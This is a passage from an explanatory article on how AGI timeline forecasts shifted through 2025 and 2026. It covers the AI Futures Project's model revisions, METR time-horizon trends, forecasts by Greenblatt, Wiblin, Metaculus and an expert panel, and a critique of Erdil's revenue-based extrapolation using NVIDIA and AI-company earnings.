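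Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland and worked at METR at the time, objected that METR bases its task lengths on people who succeeded. If only one person in ten thousand can do a task, and does it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that completed such tasks 30% of the time would have a horizon of less than an hour, even though it would be far better at them than people in general. Lifland agreed that this was odd. He would prefer to time a typical worker and assume that they always finish eventually.

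The first argument shows at most that the trend must bend eventually. It gives no reason to expect the bend before 2030 instead of in the 2050s, and Filan asked about this. Lifland answered that he had estimated how much harder some jumps between task lengths are than others, without looking at the dates this would imply, and had then fitted the curve to those estimates as well as he could. He also gave some weight to matching past data. He expects an early sign of the bend to be that AI's success rate falls less steeply as tasks get longer, and he said this didn't seem to be happening yet. He thinks the shape of the curve and the horizon required are probably the method's two biggest weaknesses.

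### Where the five years came from

To compare the models, the AI Futures Project ran both with Lifland's median settings and a superexponential trend, and asked each for the date of the old milestone, the superhuman coder. The old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. (With an exponential trend, the old model would have given September 2028, and the gap would have been a little over three years.) The difference breaks down roughly as follows:

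| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years later |
| New estimates for the settings, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year later |

The two years in the first row have two causes. The old model ignored diminishing returns. If AI doubled the output of a company's researchers and kept it doubled, software in the model would improve twice as fast for ever. In practice researchers find the easy improvements first, so the extra speed fades unless the amount of research keeps growing. The authors hadn't realised they were assuming the extra speed would last.

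The old model also overestimated how much AI short of a superhuman coder would speed up research. It assumed that an AI halfway to that level, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it three times as fast. About half of the overestimate came from a bug in this calculation, and the rest from a method that the authors now consider too optimistic.

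The last row corrects an omission in the old model, which included only labour. Even a company with a thousand AI programmers has to test their ideas on a limited number of chips.

New evidence played a smaller part. About 0.6 years of the total came from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had expected, and this figure doesn't account for the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. The projections for computing power and staff may also reflect some new evidence. But the AI Futures Project says better modelling changed its views more than anything it had observed, so the later date doesn't mean that AI progress had stalled.

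The new date may not be reliable. The same people, using the same basic method, had moved the model's output by five years in eight months, mostly by correcting their own assumptions. Corrections to such models can also produce earlier dates. The team mentions an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some badly wrong settings moved the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

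In April 2025, Lifland's preferred version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model probably contained mistakes he hadn't found. His own forecast therefore needed less revision than the model's.

### What the authors believed afterwards

Kokotajlo was less comfortable with the new model because he felt it clashed with his intuition that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how much had changed in the previous five. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, which gave 2029 with his settings.

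He also tested how much that date depended on the shape of the trend. With a purely exponential trend and everything else unchanged, the model predicted the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later. With an exponential trend that doubled every four months, as METR's data had recently seemed to do, it predicted 2030. Rejecting the superexponential curve, which titotal considered the weakest part of the old model, could therefore delay the date by five years or by only one, depending on whether the recent pace lasts.

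Kokotajlo thought the trend had sped up in 2024 because companies had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute, companies can't keep increasing its share, so he suspected that growth would fall back towards its older rate.

Both men then adjusted the model's output by judgement:

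| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's settings, Automated Coder | | late 2030 | 2062 |
| Lifland's own view, Automated Coder | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |

Lifland moved his median later mainly to allow for unknown errors and for the possibility that companies will run short of good training data, which the model doesn't treat separately. His distribution is lopsided, with the 10th percentile five years before the median and the 90th more than fifty years after it.

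Kokotajlo kept the model's median as his own but widened the spread in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

### What the newspapers got wrong

Several papers reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. Some of the delay they reported came from comparing the mode of the authors' old forecast with the median of a new one. The AI Futures Project listed two other errors. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also mistook the date on the model's website, which was based on Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's forecast. The page had a note identifying the settings as Lifland's, but the team made Kokotajlo's the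 default to prevent further confusion.

The delay itself was real, just smaller than reported. The team published its authors' median dates for AGI, by which it means TED-AI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

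Over the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. These changes reversed only a small part of earlier moves of about thirty or forty years in the other direction. The team's best reconstruction of Kokotajlo's median in 2018 is 2070, and Lifland's in 2021 was 2060.

### The reversal in 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo kept their longer forecasts for about three months. By April 2026 Lifland had moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo had moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both also brought their TED-AI medians forward by about a year and a half.

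New evidence accounted for more of this change than of the last one. METR had released a revised set of tasks, on which the trend was steeper, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept up the fast pace that Kokotajlo had expected to fade. He cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. The AI Futures Project also pointed to the growth of Claude Code, which had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

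One of the changes was a judgement by Kokotajlo, though, who was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. With a steady four-month doubling time, that alone would bring the forecast date forward by about six months. Lowering the requirement may well be a reasonable response to using the model, but METR's measurements don't show whether it is.

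By August the team was unhappy with relying on time horizons at all. There was no agreement on which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or on how sharply the trend should bend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways of estimating the date. The team most trusts the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

A simplified version needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were:

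- AI currently makes the engineers 2 times as fast.
- The extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The answer changes with the first two numbers as follows, counting from the middle of August 2026:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
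|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The lowest estimate of uplift comes from a METR study that found a speed-up factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The highest comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. These estimates of how useful AI is today differ greatly, but the choice between them changes the forecast date by less than three years, because a few extra doublings don't take long at this pace.

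The doubling time matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. It comes mostly from two surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up, first at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. The first figure is the median from a group picked for heavy use of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't quite comparable. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to three and a half months because the model in the second survey was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, partly out of deference to colleagues. With a starting uplift of 2, the formula gives a date after 2035 only if the doubling time is more than two years.

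A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments, that speeding up a programmer produces nothing if there is no programmer. An Automated Coder has to work without people, so the reader wanted evidence of AI doing that, and thought it should count for much more than any speed-up. The full model addresses this by estimating what share of coding tasks AI can do and assuming that it will eventually be able to do them all. Erdil would presumably say that this assumption is the main point in dispute.

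The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The authors guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He also compared real events with *AI 2027*, the scenario he had helped write, in which an Automated Coder arrives at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. He estimated that events were running at 75% of the scenario's speed, which would stretch the 21 months to 28 and put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

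The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the three methods are less independent than they look, because the same people chose the settings for each and all three feed into the same model of how AI research works. The authors admit that they may have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing settings, but Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift formula before choosing his uplift settings.

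The dates in the August update were only slightly earlier than in April, and were now conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo still disagreed about as much as before. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* worried about this because Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was by then less than two and a half years away. If they were learning from the same events, their forecasts should have been converging. Lifland called the disagreement "somewhat concerning", and the team said in another reply that it was causing "angst". It is a reason to be cautious about the model, since two of its builders, using the same data and equations, could not settle a difference of about four years over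 when TED-AI would arrive.

### November 2026

The latest change followed a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times.

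In a response in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". His colleagues also favoured 2027 in their November update. AI research is automated that year in their story, and newspapers had reported ten months earlier that they had abandoned the date.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. Anthropic removed the most important parts of the report before publication, saying they could help competitors, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". The estimated speed-up also comes from scores on well-specified tests, the kind of work AI does best. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

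Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found the report surprising. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and he thought people who changed their dates sharply in November should have done so months before. He still didn't go as far as the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and said he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

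## Other forecasters and panels with later dates

In 2025, several forecasters not involved in the AI Futures Project's model also moved their dates later, for their own reasons. Those who published again in early 2026 moved them back toward earlier dates. The largest expert panel, by contrast, gives a date around 2050.

### Why 2025 disappointed people

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, gave the most detailed account of a move to later dates. He forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated, including choosing experiments as well as writing code. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that this would happen by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, but his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

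He had thought that 2025 might be an exceptional year because companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning. In such a year, he wrote, AI might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by GPT-5's release in August, but it didn't. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, and he suspected that the extra speed came from a single jump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3.

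His lower figure for 2029 comes from a chain of three steps:

- AI has to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days, which would take about four years. Getting there by the start of 2028 would need a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance.
- AI then has to take over all the engineering in AI research. His median for this step was about two years.
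- Finally it has to take over the rest of the research, which he thought might take from three months to a year and a half.

So even if the first step went unusually fast, the other two would probably run past the start of 2029. A commenter asked whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tried to explain the general change of mood in an episode recorded on 29 January (80,000 Hours, 2026). The first reasoning models had caused great excitement at the end of 2024. Developers trained them on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped the skill would carry over to work that is harder to check. Similar transfer had happened before, when training chatbots to follow instructions improved almost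 everything people used them for. But the reasoning models got much better at mathematics without becoming able to organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline, because it closed off one route to very rapid progress.

Wiblin's other main reason was the cost of giving reasoning models longer to think, which seemed to account for more than two-thirds of their improvement. Going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but there weren't enough chips in the world to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary questions.

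He also described the view of Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed Erdil and Besiroglu hard about their late dates. Patel remarked that AI was becoming impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expected, but useful only at the slower rate expected by people with long ones. Patel's essays and interviews popularized one explanation for this, which is that AI lacks "continual learning". New employees get much better over their first few months because they notice what works and remember it. A language model doesn't, so it is about as good at the job after three months as in the first week.

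### How many people moved

FutureSearch's chart of published medians covers fifteen people and groups. Dario Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later between 2025 and 2026, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved earlier during 2025. Wildeford's move is notable because he came 14th among the 421 people whose predictions about AI in 2025 Epoch AI examined in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. FutureSearch does not give his reasons for moving later.

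The chart then turns around. Everyone on it who published a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier, including its author.

This is weaker evidence of a consensus than it sounds. The author included only people who had published at least two precise forecasts with ranges, and people who have changed their minds have more reason to publish a second one. The forecasts also cover different events. Metaculus's definition of AGI, for example, requires robots. The author rounded the forecasts to four dates, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025". The people on the chart also influence one another. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic, three of the fifteen, all worked on the forecasts for *AI 2027*.

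### Greenblatt and Wiblin change their minds

Timelines were already getting shorter when Wiblin published his explanation of the longer ones. He later said the explanation might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 near the end of 2025, and over December thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to work on large projects alone. On the same day in early February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, and he made most of that change in February. This is the same deadline as "the start of 2029", so his probability was roughly back to its level at the start of 2025, although the deadline was now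 over a year closer.

Greenblatt had been most impressed by AI's work on software that is easy and cheap to check. An AI can write tests for such a program and then keep fixing the program until it passes. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests catch most of them, so it can keep making progress for a very long time. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he estimated would take people between 3 and 30 years of work, and the AI got through what looked like 3 to 12 months of it. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now put it at around twenty times as long, and thought a factor of well over a hundred was possible.

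Most AI research is different, because it takes research taste and testing an idea can require an expensive training run. When Greenblatt gave the same system a hard problem in AI research, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It spent most of its effort on small adjustments because it was poor at finding good ideas. He thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks.

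Greenblatt shortened his timeline anyway, partly because AI had done more than he expected. He also thought he was seeing the time horizon grow faster than exponentially, sooner than he had predicted, on the tasks where an AI can most easily correct its own mistakes. Lifland's model assumes this kind of growth, but titotal saw no evidence for it. Greenblatt's observation gives Lifland some support, but only for those tasks.

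Greenblatt's new median was early 2031 for a slightly easier milestone, at which a leading company would be better off firing all its AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later, in 2034, but he expected a wait of only about 1.75 years between the two if the first arrived before 2035. Part of the reason for the difference is that medians don't add up when a delay might be very long. Suppose two steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median for the pair is eleven years. The gap between a forecaster's medians for two milestones can therefore be much longer than the wait the forecaster expects between them.

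None of these figures was very firm. Greenblatt said he had moved towards later dates in the week before he published, just from thinking about the question more.

Wiblin's forecast changed less. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" to see fully automated AI research in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028, given some surprising breakthroughs, and found 2029 or 2030 plausible. In his second account for 80,000 Hours, recorded on 3 July, he moved each date a year earlier, making 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible.

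He went through seven pieces of evidence from 2026 and counted five developments in favour of an earlier date:

- AI agents became very useful about a year before he would have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research.
- Anthropic's new model Mythos was about three months ahead of the company's earlier trend.
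- Long thinking times turned out to cost less than he had believed.

On the last point, he took back much of what he had said in January. Redwood Research had found that when AI completes one of METR's tasks, it costs about 3% as much as a person would, and that this share hadn't risen as the tasks got longer. The AI was reasoning for longer mainly because people were giving it bigger tasks.

Only AI's poor performance at messy work made him expect a later date. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm had ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them.

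### Why Wiblin still thinks the mid-2030s possible

In July, Wiblin still saw a very real chance that the whole process would take until the mid-2030s, citing four things that nobody yet knows.

One question is how many of a researcher's skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. It might need the insight of the field's best scientists, or mediocre judgement might be enough if very large numbers of copies worked very fast. Another is whether today's models lack some essential ability that current training methods can't easily supply, such as having original ideas or learning from a few examples in an unfamiliar field. Patel's point about continual learning concerns this second question. Wiblin noticed, however, that AI agents had become useful without any progress on continual learning that he could see. AI can evidently sell well without continual learning, though it may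 still need that ability to do a whole job.

The third unknown is how much reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves AI at everything else. The disappointment of 2025 suggested it didn't help much, but Wiblin said outsiders still had almost no idea and the companies weren't publishing whatever they knew. A company could settle much of this by publishing its experiments.

Finally, a company that automated all of its researchers might not have enough chips for their experiments. Wiblin thought the pace of research might then only double, or might rise ten or twenty times. He thought these four questions mainly divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from people who think it is 15 to 25 years away.

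Like Besiroglu and Lifland, he expects growth in computing power to slow. He thinks this will happen by about 2030, when AI companies will be running out of chips and memory to divert from phones and games consoles.

### The expert panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

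The institute first asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. This is demanding, because a single occupation in which AI falls short could delay the date for years. Panellists also have to allow for the time their colleagues would take to agree.

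| | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Median year, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that chance included, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. They put a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, again supposing that it happens, which is 60% overall. A straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions, and perhaps no single expert gave both.

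The institute can't tell from this question whether the panel followed the swings of 2025 and 2026, but it did repeat another question from the summer of 2025, on how important a technology AI will be by 2040. On a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, the experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two surveys were nine months apart, a period that included the gloomy autumn of 2025, so they would miss any dip in between.

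The panel's short-range forecasts have been too low. In a survey at the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert thought the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each but three different problems between them, so the jump looked bigger than it was.

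In the spring survey, the experts' median forecast was that the longest 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos.

These misses are a good reason to put AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does. How much earlier is unclear, because benchmark scores are weak evidence of when AI will master the last profession on the list. The panellists don't seem to connect benchmark scores closely with AGI either. The superforecasters' median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years before the experts' date and nineteen years before the superforecasters' own date for AGI.

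### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus dates appear in the news more often than the institute's, and they moved further. The site has two questions about AGI, and people often confuse them.

The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Anthony (2020), the user who posed it, wanted tests that a typical graduate could pass easily. An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four of them for a single system:

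- It passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.
- It scores 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to.
- It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- It learns the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

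AI has long been able to do much harder mathematics than this. But developers train language models on a large part of the internet, which probably contains more than ten SAT papers, so the date may be later because of a technicality.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), includes general skill with robots in its definition of general AI. 80,000 Hours criticizes this definition in *Shrinking AGI timelines* as both too strict and too loose. Robots lag behind other kinds of AI, so AI might be able to do remote jobs long before it meets the definition. But the definition doesn't mention long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

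The community's median dates moved as follows:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median forecast for general AI moved more than two years later during 2025, then three years earlier by October 2026. The later end of the forecast range moved earlier by even more. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after June 2045. By October 2026, according to Metaculus, they gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2036.

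The median for weakly general AI hardly moved over the same year, but forecasters now put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Under the early version's rules, the milestone dates from the first public description of a system that judges later accept, so forecasters were giving about a one in four chance that it had already happened.

### Evidence or mood

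Wiblin suspected that the mood had changed more than the technology. He thought people had been too calm in October 2025 and were probably too alarmed in February 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index supports his view. By his account, it had been rising at about the same fast rate since September 2024, and GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was on trend. He suggested that AI might have become good enough for ordinary workplaces at the end of 2025, so people suddenly found a use for it even though it was improving no faster than before.

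He also cited a study of predictions that people with fairly short timelines made at the start of 2025. This was apparently the Epoch AI study in which Wildeford came 14th. On average, their predictions about tests of AI's abilities were about right. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. Many forecasters therefore moved their dates later in a year when AI's abilities roughly matched optimists' predictions and its revenue far exceeded them.

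Greenblatt's 25% for the start of 2029 had included a real chance of a leap in 2025. When the leap didn't come, it was reasonable for him to lower the figure, even though AI was still improving quickly.

His return to earlier dates is easier to check, because in August 2025 he had predicted steady progress for a year or two and a time horizon that doubled every 170 days. By March 2026, with results for newer models, he put the doubling time over 2025 at roughly three and a half months, or about 105 days, which is much closer to the 96-day pace he had considered unlikely. Wiblin's statements are harder to assess, because he didn't specify beforehand what would count as a breakthrough. He said in January that automated AI research in 2028 would take "some surprising breakthroughs", and in July that some had arrived.

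Ajeya Cotra, who debated Erdil and Kokotajlo in 2023, published her forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, before the February releases. The longest 50% time horizon METR had then reported was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. By July, according to 80,000 Hours, the best models could often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours, so the results that changed other people's minds were close to what she had expected. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She underestimated revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined annual rate of $110 billion by December, but by July OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion. Her forecast for 2025 had also been too low.

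## Will AI revenue growth slow before remote work is automated?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. These errors matter more for Erdil's forecast than for most, because his late date comes largely from expecting revenue growth to slow. He used revenue because he found no better trend to extend. No benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, and workers' share of American income changes so slowly that extending it would give a date a century or more away. He chose the revenue of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, because it publishes results every quarter and sells to all kinds of buyers, not only AI companies.

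### The $20 trillion threshold

The revenue level that Erdil equates with full automation is the pay of the world's remote workers, which he estimated in four steps:

- American workers receive about 60% of the country's output.
- Remote jobs account for 46% of that pay, or about $7.4 trillion a year.
- The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
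- Most countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowered the total to $20 trillion.

The last step is a judgement, and it removes a third of the total.

### Three ways to extend the trend

Erdil extrapolated NVIDIA's revenue to $20 trillion in three ways. If revenue kept doubling at a constant pace, it would get there in 7 to 8 years, or by about 2033. But since early 2023 it had grown closer to linearly, adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue times four) every quarter. At that rate it would take about 250 years, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic. He preferred a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% under linear growth.

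His main example of a sudden slowdown was the end of the dotcom boom. The combined revenue of the world's internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then became about ten times slower, and inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

The comparison shows that an industry can grow this fast for ten years and then stop, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will slow down. In today's prices, $800 billion in 2000 is roughly $1.5 trillion, more than three times NVIDIA's annualised revenue in late 2026. If AI revenue followed the internet's path exactly, it could more than triple before slowing.

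The AI Futures Project accepts that every earlier technology sector that grew this quickly has levelled off, but thinks AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything. Erdil partly agrees, but expects the broad automation that would make AI an exception to come late.

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% was "not load-bearing" because any slowdown would lead to his conclusion that the wait will last multiple decades. He did not publish a calculation to show this, but it is simple. NVIDIA's annualised revenue at the start of 2025 was roughly $156 billion, so revenue had to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If growth then falls by 30% with each doubling, the second takes 1 ÷ 0.7 years, or about 17 months, the third takes about two years, and so on.

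| Growth lost with each doubling | Time for seven doublings | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | early 2032 |
| 10% | 10 years | end of 2034 |
| 20% | 15 years | early 2040 |
| 30% | 26 years | early 2051 |

So the claim that slowing growth implies a multi-decade wait is wrong. If growth falls by 10% with each doubling, the wait is only three years longer. For the wait to reach twenty years, growth has to fall by about 25% with each doubling. The multi-decade conclusion depends on how sharply growth slows, and the dotcom boom doesn't settle that because it is a single example.

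### NVIDIA's results since the forecast

NVIDIA took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, up 103% on a year earlier. The same assumptions as in the table above give these predictions for the October quarter:

| Path from early 2025 | Predicted revenue, quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line, as Erdil drew it | $74 billion |
| 30% of growth lost per doubling | $112 billion |
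| 20% lost | $118 billion |
| 10% lost | $125 billion |
| No slowdown | $131 billion |
| **Actual** | **$115.8 billion** |

Erdil didn't believe revenue would follow his straight line, and the data rule it out. On that line, quarterly revenue would rise by $5 billion each quarter, but it rose by almost $20 billion between July and October.

NVIDIA's results can't yet be used to tell steady doubling from a gradual slowdown. The actual figure falls between the 20% and 30% paths, which appears to support Erdil's forecast, but the four curved paths are still close together, and a slightly different guess about the first doubling would change which of them fits best. Revenue growth also rose, from about 65% a year between the start of 2025 and October 2025 to 103% over the following year, whereas on Erdil's path it should have been falling.

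NVIDIA's forecasts point to a slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, NVIDIA expects growth of about 75% in the financial year that ends in January 2028, up from an earlier forecast of about 70%. At 75% a year, revenue takes about 15 months to double, so growth would be roughly 20% slower than it is now. NVIDIA also expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027. That quarter has an extra week, and without it revenue would be only about 4% higher than in the October quarter. However, NVIDIA usually beats its forecasts for the next quarter. It also says it can't make enough chips to meet demand, so its growth partly reflects how fast its suppliers can build factories.

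The world's stock of AI computing power provides a separate check. By Epoch AI's estimate, new capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold during 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most of that slowdown came before Erdil wrote his essay. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

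### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Companies buy chips because they expect to sell what the chips produce. AI companies' revenue therefore measures more directly how much work customers pay AI to do, and it has grown much faster than NVIDIA's.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
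| OpenAI (unconfirmed) | about $3.4 billion | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from its filings with the US financial regulator ahead of its public share sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the two 2026 figures, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives the 2025 figure. OpenAI has not published its results. Its $10 billion figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, who also said that revenue had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and nearly threefold in a year. The earlier OpenAI figures in the table are calculated from those growth rates.

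Anthropic's revenue figures include everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI's include only its own share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. This makes their combined total slightly unreliable, but by their own figures the two companies earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion annualised, about 5.6 times as much as a year before.

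Newspapers more often quote run rates, which usually multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve. None of the recent ones is confirmed. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report from August. That figure was probably about right, since Anthropic's filed revenue for the third quarter comes to $68 billion a year. However, Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* says the company left the space for a run rate blank in its first prospectus. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and says the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

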